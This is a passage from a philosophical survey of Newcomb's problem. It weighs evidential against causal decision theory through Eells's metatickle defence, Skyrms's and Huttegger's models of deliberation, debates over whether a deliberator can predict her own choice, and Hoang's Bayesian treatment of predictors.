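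The same assumption leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer reasons that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have found $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so she doesn't want to switch. Two-boxers instead hold the forecast fixed. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 thinks that taking one box would have got her nothing, so she doesn't want to switch either. Fourny and his co-authors regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational, but making different assumptions about how the forecast depends on the choice.

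They prove that exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium exists in every finite game without chance in which players move in turn, can see the earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* extends the idea to games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves. These games have at most one equilibrium, and some have none. Players who believe in each other's powers of prediction make the same choices even if that belief is false.

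None of this requires backward causation. Fourny and colleagues compare the link between choice and forecast to the correlation between measurements on two entangled photons, where neither measurement causes the result of the other. The comparison helps show that their assumption is coherent, but a two-boxer can agree and still deny, as Gibbard and Harper do, that the assumption holds in Newcomb's problem.

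The assumption is also stronger than Beth needs, because she can't see into her box. When Mary's turn comes, she can see that Peter has already trusted her. If she cheated, she would be like someone who looked inside the opaque box, saw the million and then took both. To cooperate, she has to keep believing that Peter would have foreseen her cheating, even after seeing that he trusted her.

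## Where does deliberation end if she keeps updating on her own leanings?

When Alf faced the perfect predictor, he revised his self-prediction upwards from 0.01 while the probability of a full box given one-boxing stayed at 1. Huttegger notes that if these conditional probabilities stay fixed, an evidential decision theorist who deliberates will almost always end by taking one box, even when the predictor is only 90% accurate. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that they would change, because a careful deliberator gets to know her own beliefs and desires, and her act is then no longer evidence about what is in the box. EDT then works with the same probabilities as CDT and recommends taking both boxes.

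### The metatickle defence

Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her finger whenever the million is in the box, and only then. She then knows whether the box is full before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The tickle screens off the act from the contents, and V is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes whether or not she feels it. No real agent has such a tickle, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of what she believes and wants always screens off the act from the contents in the same way. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

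Eells assumed that the prediction and the act have a common cause, some feature of the agent that the predictor detected and that also leads her to choose as she does. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates the idea with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smoking is harmless in this example, but smokers get more cancer, so a naive evidential decision theorist would give up smoking. Yet the gene makes people smoke only by making them enjoy it. Among people who enjoy smoking equally, smokers are no more likely to carry the gene than abstainers. Someone who knows how much she likes cigarettes therefore learns nothing from smoking about whether she has the gene.

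In Newcomb's problem, let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let C be the feature that leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing. Khan sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. C can affect her act only through T, so P(one box | T and C) = P(one box | T and not C).
2. She knows T, so its probability is 1 and it drops out: P(one box | C) = P(one box | not C).
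3. If the act is independent of C, then C is independent of the act: P(C | one box) = P(C | both boxes).
4. The contents of the box depend on C, so P(full | one box) = P(full | both boxes).

Alf was already in this position when he faced the judge of character, who knew nothing about him that he didn't know himself.

The first step needs the most defending, because the common cause might also interfere with how she reasons. Eells replied that a rational agent will think this influence insignificant compared with the training and genetic make-up that made her rational. He also assumed that the cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its two effects, meaning that once we know whether the cause is present, neither effect is further evidence of the other. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT without that assumption.

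Huttegger points to a different gap, calling Eells and Jeffrey's treatment of deliberation "somewhat cavalier". Jeffrey held that an agent acts on the probabilities she has at the end of deliberation, and that she learns nothing from her act beyond those probabilities. But neither he nor Eells properly explained how she gets from her first probabilities to her last ones. Skyrms tried to fill in the steps and found that they need not lead her to take both boxes.

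### Skyrms's two resting points

Let p be her probability of taking one box, as before, and let the gap be P(full | one box) minus P(full | both boxes). Skyrms's model has two assumptions.

The first is about p. She becomes more confident that she will one-box while one-boxing has the higher V, and less confident while two-boxing does. If the two values are equal, p stays the same. This makes sense if she expects to follow her rule and takes the current values as her best estimate of the final ones. One-boxing has the higher V exactly when the gap exceeds 0.001, so p rises when the gap is above 0.001 and falls when it is below.

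The second assumption is Eells's idea in mathematical form. The gap depends continuously on p and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain of what she will do has learned nearly everything about her own attitudes.

For example, suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p). It is 0.8 when she is undecided (p = 1/2), the same as with the 90% predictor, and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

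| Her probability of taking one box | Gap | V(one box) − V(both boxes) | What happens to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | −$680 | Falls to zero |
| 0.03% | 0.001 | 0 | Stays, but the slightest change grows |
| 1% | 0.032 | $30,680 | Rises |
| 50% | 0.8 | $799,000 | Rises |
| 99% | 0.032 | $30,680 | Rises |
| 99.97% | 0.001 | 0 | Stays, and returns after a small change |
| 99.99% | 0.0003 | −$680 | Falls back |

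Charles, who starts out undecided, moves towards one-boxing. As he grows more confident that he will one-box, his choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the opaque box, until at 99.97% confidence the two acts look equally good to him. If he were any surer, he would prefer two-boxing for the extra thousand, and if he were less sure, he would prefer one-boxing for the million. So he stops there, almost certain that he will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

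The other stable resting point is certainty of two-boxing, which she reaches only if she starts out almost certain of it. With this formula, even Alf, who starts at 1%, rises to the same resting point as Charles. The exact figures depend on the formula, but the pattern holds for any gap that is above 0.001 in the middle and fades continuously to zero at both ends, because such a gap must equal 0.001 somewhere near each end.

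This is bad for Eells, because EDT arguably permits either act when their values are equal, while CDT never permits one-boxing. It also complicates the test of reflective stability, because an agent who is 99% confident that she will one-box still has reason to do so, but no longer has one at 99.99%.

### Eells's reply about urgency

Eells answered in 1984 with his own model. As Sobel describes it, the agent calculates the value of each act, leans towards one, recalculates given that leaning, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells also included in the model her attitude to how urgently she must act. An agent who wants to finish deliberating avoids indecision late in the process, and Eells argued that this takes her past Skyrms's resting point to two-boxing.

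Huttegger objects that a person's tendency to rush or procrastinate isn't part of EDT. EDT ranks acts by V, so a theory that also includes urgency is a different theory, and showing that it agrees with CDT doesn't reconcile EDT with CDT. He also thinks it's unclear why urgency should lead to two-boxing rather than one-boxing.

The table supports that second worry. An agent resting at 99.97% is almost certain to one-box. If she changes her mind gradually, she can reach two-boxing only by passing through intermediate probabilities, where one-boxing is ahead by as much as $799,000. A sudden jump could get her there. If she were at 99.99% when time ran out and did whatever had the higher V, she would take both boxes for a $680 advantage. According to Khan, Eells allowed discontinuous changes, so a jump like this may be what he needed. But then her choice depends on whether she happens to be above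 or below 99.97% when she stops.

### Letting the link keep fading

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and replaces the second. He sees no reason for a rational deliberator to stop thinking just because the two acts have the same value. As long as her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about her own inclinations, and what she learns could break the tie.

In his model the gap no longer depends on p. The two conditional probabilities get closer for as long as they differ, and once they are equal, they stay equal. He calls this the independence dynamics. It continues to operate even when V is equal for both acts, so Charles can't get stuck.

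Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with every minute of thought:

| Minutes of deliberation | Gap | V(one box) − V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $99,000 |
| 6 | 0.0125 | $11,500 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | −$219 |
| 13 | 0.0001 | −$902 |
| No limit | 0 | −$1,000 |

For more than nine minutes she becomes steadily more confident that she will take one box. Then the values cross, and her confidence starts to fall. Since the gap never widens again, it keeps falling until she is certain she will take both.

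Huttegger first works this out for an agent whose two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Both then converge to one half, and V ends at $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Even odds on the million are odd for someone certain of two-boxing, but they result from making the probabilities add up to 1. When he lets the probabilities vary separately, she still ends up certain of two-boxing, and on one natural way of filling in the details, she also becomes certain that the box is empty. Skyrms's resting point is fragile too, because even if the gap stopped shrinking whenever the acts tied, the smallest further reduction would make her favour taking both boxes.

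The model shows where deliberation ends if it goes on for ever, but getting there can take a long time. Suppose the logarithm of her odds on one-boxing changes in proportion to the difference in V, as in the replicator dynamics, which Khan lists among the rules in frequent use. For the first ten minutes the difference is enormous and favours one-boxing. After that it favours two-boxing, but never by more than $1,000, so she would need about 19 hours to get back to the odds she started with. Other rules might bring her back sooner, but under this one an agent in a hurry takes one box, which is the opposite of what Eells hoped urgency would do.

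### When the predictor knows more than she does

Huttegger thinks the link won't fade if the agent believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. However long she examines her own beliefs and desires, she will still think the predictor had evidence she can't reach, so her act will remain a sign of what that evidence was.

Huttegger says such an agent lacks integrity, meaning that her choice doesn't rest purely on her probabilities, her desires and the decision rule she considers correct. If even full knowledge of these fails to screen off her act from the box, she must believe that something else influences what she does. Huttegger considers this a peculiar and uncomfortable position. He concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

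A causal decision theorist can also believe that her reasons don't fully determine her choice. She still takes both boxes, because U ignores the link, but Huttegger says she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

Lewis had raised a broader version of this worry. He accepted that the metatickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows herself, but thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since its users have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories.

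That seems reasonable for comparing theories. In Newcomb's problem, though, very little hidden knowledge is enough to defeat the defence. She will two-box only if the gap falls below 0.001. If she thinks the predictor would be right 50.1% of the time about each act, even given everything she could learn about herself, the gap settles at 0.002 and one-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. To two-box, she has to believe that the predictor has practically no advantage over her. José Luis Bermúdez takes something like this view of realistic cases. Gallow reports in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that Bermúdez thinks an agent can obtain all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides, so her act adds nothing to that information.

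### Popcorn and Death in Damascus

Even if the link fades completely, EDT doesn't always agree with CDT. In Sobel's cinema example, the woman is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, but going to get some would be strong evidence that it hasn't. Going has the higher V at the start, so she leans towards going, which makes her more confident that there is popcorn. If the link then fades, she keeps that confidence, and EDT still recommends going. Sobel points out that Eells's defence looked promising because Eells concentrated on problems like Newcomb's, where two-boxing is better whatever the agent comes to believe about the box.

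Khan finds a similar difficulty in another standard problem, Death in Damascus. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects her to be, and he is a reliable predictor. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and fleeing costs 1. Let s be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he will be there given that she flees. Then:

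V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

Staying and fleeing are equally good when s + f is 0.9. If Death is 99% reliable, s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99, so their sum is 1 and staying is better. If the link then fades in the way Khan thinks most plausible, s rises as fast as f falls until both reach 0.5. Their sum remains 1, so staying remains better and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. A causal decision theorist who deliberates in the way Joyce proposes would instead flee with probability 0.474. Huttegger's model can give the same probability only if Tereza's deliberation follows a very particular route.

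In Newcomb's problem, the acts tie when the difference between the two conditional probabilities has a particular value. That difference shrinks as the correlation between act and prediction fades, so she must pass the tie before reaching independence. In Death in Damascus, the acts tie when the sum of the two conditional probabilities has a particular value, and fading can leave that sum unchanged.

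### A link that can't fade

Huttegger draws his simpler model as a square. One side measures her probability of two-boxing, and the other measures P(full | both boxes). A perfect predictor belongs on the bottom edge, where a full box and two-boxing never go together. Deliberation along this edge flows to one-boxing, since V(one box) is $999,000 higher at every point between the corners. (The inequality printed in his paper at this point is the wrong way round, but he has the direction of the flow right.)

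She would have to leave the boundary of the square to end up taking both boxes. Huttegger mentions in a note that under many models of deliberation, an agent who starts on the boundary never reaches the interior. He treats this as a small caveat because two-boxing still attracts almost every starting point, but a perfect predictor puts her at one of the exceptions.

Skyrms's nice demon theorem gives a reason for her to stay there. He asked whether some reasonable model of deliberation would always make V and U agree in the limit, as the agent becomes certain of her act. He required the conditional probabilities to change continuously, because otherwise they could jump into agreement at the last moment by what he calls "a kind of deliberational miracle". He also required the agent to be coherent, meaning nobody can make a Dutch book against her. The theorem is that no model meets these requirements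 for every coherent starting point.

His counterexample is the nice demon, a predictor that is never wrong. A coherent agent can't raise the probability of a mismatch between prediction and choice from zero, so V and U still rank the choices differently when deliberation ends.

In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a wrong forecast stays at zero for the same reason. The gap therefore stays at 1 as long as she is undecided, and under Skyrms's first assumption her deliberation ends in one-boxing.

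For the link between her act and the box's contents to disappear, she would have to change her mind about the predictor a lot. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that her act is no evidence about what is in the box. Then she must give a wrong forecast a probability of one half, whatever she thinks the box contains. If she began by trusting a perfect predictor, she would have gone from no chance of an error to a 50% chance just by thinking about her own desires.

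This raises some doubt about Huttegger's model when the predictor is very good but not perfect. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent turns from one-boxing towards two-boxing, then by the midpoint she sees hardly any link between her choice and the prediction, and she thinks a wrong forecast about 50% likely instead of 1%. Coherence requires her present probability to be the average of the ones she expects to have later, so she can't coherently foresee this change. But she may not foresee it, and a bettor could exploit her only by knowing which way her opinion would move. With a perfect predictor, her probability of a wrong forecast starts at zero and can only go up, so the bettor doesn't need that knowledge. This difference between a perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one concerns the course of deliberation rather than the size of V.

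### Can the defence apply to a perfect predictor at all?

Metatickles are supposed to make the probability of a full box the same given either act. Suppose she knows T, her complete beliefs and desires at some moment, and still thinks she might take either one box or both. With a perfect predictor, the probability of a full box given T is 1 if she takes one and 0 if she takes both, so T hasn't screened off her act from the contents of the box. The defence fails at its first step, because C goes with one-boxing every time, whatever T is. If T instead leaves her certain of her act, the probability of a full box given the other act is undefined, and she again has to choose a value for it.

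Slips make matters worse for Eells. He needed to show that if her beliefs and desires screen off her *decision*, they also screen off her *act*. Armendt works out a condition that would allow this inference, which he calls symmetric fallibility. Roughly, given her beliefs and desires and a full opaque box, she must be exactly as likely to decide on both boxes and take one by mistake as to decide on one and take both by mistake. The same must hold given an empty box. But a perfect predictor foresees mistakes too, so she can take one box by mistake only when the opaque box is full, and both by mistake only when it is empty. Any chance of either mistake therefore violates the condition for one state of the box.

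Skyrms says that if the act an agent settles on has a final probability below 1, there is plenty of room for the misleading correlation to survive. Beth, who carries out 99% of her decisions, is such an agent.

Huttegger might say that an agent in this position lacks integrity, since her beliefs and desires don't account for everything the predictor knew. But perhaps she just hasn't finished thinking. Suppose Beth never slips, and the predictor has worked out in advance what someone with her probabilities, desires and rule would conclude. When she reaches the same conclusion, she takes one box for the reasons EDT gives her, and no hidden factor has influenced her. Her choice meets his definition of integrity, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes. He could answer that by then she knows the box is full, so her act provides no further evidence. That is true, but two-boxing never had the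 higher V before she reached that point.

Discussing the philosopher Reuben Stern, Gallow observes more generally that EDT recommends that an agent take the extra thousand if she can do so by a method the predictor can't foresee, but give it up if she thinks the predictor could foresee her choice however she made it. Introspection would help her only if it gave her such a method, and she is certain that none exists against a perfect predictor.

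A defender of the metatickle could still object to her starting point. Skyrms concedes that his theorem may not be decisive, because someone might argue that certain special agents shouldn't be allowed probabilities like those in the nice demon case. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that she isn't allowed to be certain, while still deciding, that the forecast matches whatever she does. Frank Ramsey's thesis that a person's present choice gives her no evidence about the past would have that effect. Accepting it would save the defence by ruling out a perfect predictor for anyone who is still deciding.

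## Can someone who is still deciding predict her own choice?

In the stability argument, the agent has a probability, p, that she will take one box, even though she is still deciding. Some philosophers think that nobody can have such a probability. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defended it in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). A bystander can say that Alf will probably take both boxes, and Alf could have said so yesterday. But on this view, once Alf starts asking which boxes to take, he has to treat the answer as up to him and no longer has a probability for it.

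Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, she doesn't give them probabilities at all, so there is no p. The weak thesis would help the case for one-boxing, because it amounts to the argument's third premise, that p is always above 0 and below 1.

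### Spohn's two reasons

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that no adequate model of a decision should contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. One of his reasons is that these probabilities would not affect her choice. She compares acts by how much she likes what she expects to result from each, then chooses the act she likes best, however unlikely she thought she was to choose it.

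His other reason comes from betting. Decision theorists often measure how strongly someone believes something by the price at which she would as soon buy a bet on it as sell one. If that price is $45 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, her probability of rain is 45%. Now try this on the woman who sets her alarm for a morning swim and goes one time in ten. Say that staying in bed is worth $4 more to her than swimming. Using figures from Rabinowicz, the argument goes like this:

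1. A bet on her swim that costs $10 and pays $15 gains her $5 if she swims. That outweighs the $4, so she should buy the bet and swim.
2. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 gains her only $2, so she should refuse it and stay in bed.
3. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if her probability were measurable by that ratio, she should treat the two bets alike.
4. The price she will pay therefore depends on the gain and doesn't measure a probability.
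5. If probabilities are what such prices measure, she has none for swimming.

Judging by her record, a bet that pays $100 if she swims is worth $10. But she should be willing to pay $90 for it, since she can then get up, swim, and collect the $100.

Rabinowicz points out that the first step assumes she is sure to swim once she has bet on it. She could buy the bet without having decided to swim, and someone who knows how often she turns off the alarm might hesitate. He thinks the argument can be repaired, because it is enough for the offer of a bet to raise her probability of swimming. The price she names then can't measure the probability she had before the offer. He accepts that she has no betting rate for an act she is deciding on. But he denies that she therefore has no probability for it, since bets are only a way of measuring belief, and here offering the bet changes the belief.

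*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives an example without deliberation. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he were offered a million dollars to do so, he would lie awake and his confidence would drop, but we wouldn't conclude that he had no opinion before the offer.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The swimmer agrees to a price for a $100 bet on her swim with no idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. The agreement gives her no motive to swim or to stay in bed. If she judges it by whichever would be worse for her, buying or selling, the only price she can accept is $10, which matches her 10% probability that she will swim. He admits that people are rarely that ignorant, and that Levi's rule for choosing under such ignorance would have her refuse the agreement.

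Spohn's claim that self-predictions serve no purpose is harder to dismiss. Rabinowicz replies that a probability she had before deliberating shouldn't vanish unless it does some harm, because starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. He also finds uses for it. It lets her spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. And in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one city makes the other look safer only if she notices which way she is leaning. Spohn answers that decision theory isn't a theory of how deliberation unfolds.

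With a perfect predictor, Spohn is right about what EDT recommends, because p cancels. But whether a choice is stable depends on what happens when the agent takes her own leanings into account, and to do that she has to predict her own choice.

### Levi's argument

Levi also uses bets, but he treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Here is his argument for an evidential decision theorist who prefers one box to two:

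1. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes one box. She can now combine either act with buying or refusing the bet.
2. If she takes one box, buying the bet at any price up to $100 leaves her no worse off than refusing it, and she still prefers the result to taking both boxes.
3. She should therefore be willing to pay the full $100, which makes her betting rate for one-boxing 1.
4. If her probability is her betting rate, she is certain that she will take one box.
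5. An act she is certain she won't perform isn't an option for her, so one-boxing is her only option.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a rule of rational choice would never rule out any of her options.
7. Such a rule would be empty. To avoid this, she should not give her options probabilities.

Rabinowicz objects to the third step. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he wouldn't want to accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. In the same way, someone who is still deciding may be willing to take one box and buy the bet without being willing to buy the bet on its own. Levi answers that she chooses the act and the bet together, so she can have no such doubts.

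Hájek also objects that someone may be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which act is rational, because that is what she is deliberating about. He adds that being certain she won't do something doesn't make her unable to do it. For example, a diner who is sure he will order the red wine could still order the white.

Levi concedes that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. He allows that a deliberator could coherently have self-predictions that don't affect her expected values, but considers them a "useless epiphenomenon". In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, Joyce (2002) says that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts don't help justify those acts, but he argues that no plausible account of human agency can do without such beliefs.

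So the betting arguments show that a deliberator has no ordinary betting rate for her options, but not that she has no probability for them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Ramsey defined degrees of belief by a person's choices among gambles, and on that definition a deliberator has none about her present act. But the definition is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone assistant estimates what he will do, and he can use those estimates where he has none of his own. They read Joyce as counting intentions as a kind of belief, while Ramsey kept the two apart.

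In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. Deciding would also give you a view of your future, but that view would be based on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. The example shows that a prediction isn't a decision, but a person might still predict and decide at the same time.

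Hájek has a good example against the strong thesis. You learn a great deal about someone who faces a choice, and you form an opinion about what she will do. You then discover that she is you. If the strong thesis were right, you would then have to give up your opinion, although you have lost no evidence.

### What a ban on self-prediction would change

Even if the strong thesis were right, an evidential decision theorist could still calculate V. The usual definition of P(full | one box) divides by p, but she can treat conditional probabilities as basic, as she might for acts of probability zero. Liu and Price quote Ramsey's remark that one can evidently have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. With a perfect predictor, V would therefore still be $999,000 higher for one-boxing than for two-boxing.

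But she would lose more than p. Spohn points out that if she gives an event different probabilities given different acts, she can't have an unconditional probability for the event either, because p would follow from it:

p = [P(full) − P(full | both boxes)] / [P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes)]

With a perfect predictor, an agent's probability p of taking one box equals P(full), her probability that the opaque box is full. If she doesn't assign a probability to taking one box, she therefore can't assign one to the box being full, and if she is a causal decision theorist, she can't calculate causal expected utility, U. She can still argue for two-boxing from dominance, which doesn't require P(full).

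Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of each act given the forecast, whereas EDT uses the probability of the forecast given the act. To derive the second from the first, the agent needs an unconditional probability for the forecast, which also determines her probability of one-boxing. Specifying the accuracy in both directions still determines that probability. If the predictor is 90% accurate in both, Rabinowicz's equations for such cases make it exactly one half.

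Levi's objection doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, such as the one in the stability argument. If a forecast of one box guarantees one-boxing and a forecast of two guarantees two-boxing, then P(full | one box) is 1 and P(full | both boxes) is 0, whatever the probability of each forecast, so long as both are possible. These values are therefore consistent with every p between 0 and 1.

The claim about stability does depend on self-prediction, because the test of a choice starts by supposing that the agent is confident she will make it. If a deliberator can't be confident of that, the test can't be applied. Alf would also lose his reason for taking both boxes against the judge of character, because believing that he is a two-boxer who slips 1% of the time amounts to setting p at 0.01. The LessWrong commenter's contrast between perfect and very good predictors depends on such self-predictions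 too, and would disappear without them.

A similar claim could still be made about predictions from the day before. Levi allows that people can predict their later choices, and Rabinowicz reports that Spohn came to agree. If Alf knew yesterday that he would face a perfect predictor and choose by V, he shouldn't have been 99% sure that he would take both boxes. Beth's prediction that she would take one box was consistent with what she knew about her rule. But this tests only yesterday's predictions, not whether a choice stays stable when she thinks about herself while making it.

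### Ramsey's thesis

Another of Ramsey's ideas threatens one-boxing more directly. Hájek quotes his claim that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". On this view, other people can treat her choice as a sign of what happened earlier, and so can she, later on. But while she is choosing, her choice changes only the probability of future events.

If the forecast is in the past, Ramsey's thesis makes P(full | one box) equal to P(full | both boxes). Call this probability q. V is then the same as U for each act, so an evidential decision theorist who accepts the thesis will take both boxes, however good the predictor's record. (The thesis wouldn't cover Lewis's variant, in which the forecast comes after the choice.)

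Huw Price defends the related claim that, from her own perspective, an agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has plenty, including her past choices, the choices of people like her, and slight inclinations that only she can feel.

Someone who is undecided can't accept Ramsey's thesis and also be certain that the forecast matches her choice. Ramsey's thesis requires her act to be irrelevant to what is in the box. If p is her probability of one-boxing and q is her probability that one-boxing was forecast, her probability of a wrong forecast is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, which means she is already certain what she will do. Refusing to predict herself doesn't help. As long as both acts are open and she is certain of a match, her probability that the box is full is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing,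 but Ramsey's thesis requires these to be equal.

A defender of the thesis could tell her to stop believing in the perfect match. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, discuss an example of Michael Dummett's that makes this hard to accept. For months, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!", because saying it would be good evidence that there was no bill inside. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence each time he says it, so that staying silent leaves him tuppence better off whatever is in the envelope.

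To keep Ramsey's thesis, the man would have to think a bill is equally likely whether or not he says "Click!", which seems unreasonable after months of evidence to the contrary. A causal decision theorist doesn't need him to think this, because she can accept that the word is evidence and still deny that this is a reason to pay for saying it.

### Is it a decision at all?

Late in his life, Jeffrey argued that people in Newcomb problems know too much about how their acts are correlated with states of the world. He thought they can't regard their choices as causes of what they get, so they can't see themselves as choosing freely and aren't facing a decision. If he is right, Newcomb's problem isn't a counterexample to EDT.

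Joyce replies that a deliberator's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. Making up her mind gives her new evidence about what she will do, which can outweigh any correlations she already knew about. However often Alf remembers taking both boxes, deciding now to take one gives him better evidence of what he will do than those memories. Joyce therefore holds that people in Newcomb problems can see themselves as free, and that the problems do count against EDT. Liu and Price quote his related thesis that a rational deliberator may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

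This seems right about Alf's prediction of himself. But new evidence about his act doesn't weaken the link between his act and a perfect forecast. When he decides on one box, he overrides every earlier sign that he would take both, and he becomes confident that the box is full. He can set p to any value without changing V. Joyce's reply helps the stability argument because it means Alf's record doesn't bind him to two-boxing.

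Someone can know only so much about her choice in advance. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent won't always be predictable, even to someone who has full information about her and knows that she doesn't choose at random. If a man always does the opposite of any forecast he sees, a predictor that has to show him its forecast will always be wrong. Newcomb's predictor avoids this by hiding its forecast in an opaque box. But the man can always see his own forecast, so he might be perfectly predictable to Newcomb's predictor and not to himself.

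### A predictor with no more evidence than she has

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out how the choice depends on what the predictor knows that the agent doesn't. He divides the agent into a part that predicts and a part that decides. (Rabinowicz suggested a similar division to defenders of the strong thesis, who could say that the deciding part has no access to the prediction.) In Hoang's version of the problem, the predictor calculates a probability w that she will take one box. It then tosses a biased coin that has probability w of filling the opaque box. He makes these assumptions:

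- Her own probability of one-boxing, p, is above 0 and below 1.
- She believes that the predictor follows the rules of probability and started from the same probabilities as she did.
- She believes that it has all of her evidence and possibly more.
- Once w is fixed, the coin toss is independent of her act.

Let s be the variance she expects in w, which measures how far the predictor's extra evidence might move w away from p. Hoang derives:

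P(full | one box) = p + s/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − s/(1 − p)

The gap between them is s/[p(1 − p)]. As before, one-boxing is better if the gap exceeds 0.001.

If the predictor has only her evidence, w equals p and s is zero. For example, if she thinks she is 70% likely to take one box, so does the predictor, and the box has a 70% chance of being full whatever she does. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better. Hoang calls two-boxing the only "counterfactually optimal" choice, but he defines that term by V, the expected reward conditional on the act. His result is therefore about EDT, which here gives the same advice as CDT.

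Here is what happens when she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. In the last three rows, the two values of w are equally likely:

| The predictor's probability of one-boxing, w | Gap | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 48.4% or 51.6% | 0.001 | 500,512 | 500,488 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.64 | 820,000 | 181,000 |
| 0% or 100% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

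In the second row, a little extra knowledge is enough to make one-boxing better. The last row is the perfect predictor, for which s equals p(1 − p) and the gap is 1 at every p. At the other extreme, if Alf and the predictor both put his chance of one-boxing at 1%, V is 10,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, even though the coin will match his act about 98% of the time.

Hoang also describes a game with ten boxes and a predictor that has only the agent's evidence. The predictor puts a prize in the first box that she thinks she has at most a 10% chance of choosing. She can work out which box that is, yet she must be at least 90% sure that she will choose a different one. In this game, unlike in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the value of choosing a box depends on how likely she thinks she is to choose it.

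Hoang's result for equal evidence doesn't conflict with the stability argument. If the predictor had only the agent's evidence, the agent would expect the coin to disagree with her act with probability 2p(1 − p), which is above zero whenever she is undecided. On Hoang's assumptions, an undecided agent who is certain that the coin will match her act must therefore believe that the predictor knows something about her choice that she doesn't. Huttegger associates this belief with a lack of integrity.

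With real people, the predictor's extra knowledge might not come from extra evidence. Hoang's agents immediately draw every conclusion that follows from their evidence, so two of them with the same evidence and the same starting probabilities can't disagree. A person might have all the facts the predictor has but take longer to work out what she will do, and Hoang's theorem doesn't cover her. It also doesn't cover an agent and a predictor who each have evidence the other lacks. Hoang expects that one-boxing would still look better the more the predictor knows, but he leaves the proof open.

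## What could make a predictor perfect, and does the explanation change the choice?

How an undecided agent should choose may depend on what she thinks makes the predictor perfect. The stability argument assumes that the forecast would match even an out-of-character act, and only some methods of prediction could achieve that. Some of those methods would also give a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box, in which case EDT and CDT would agree.

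### Sorting people into groups

EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect, and Neal thinks someone could build a good enough one today. It would group people by traits such as education and height. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and 20% to a group in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. At that accuracy, V is 770,000 for one box and 231,000 for both, while two-boxing keeps its $1,000 advantage in U.

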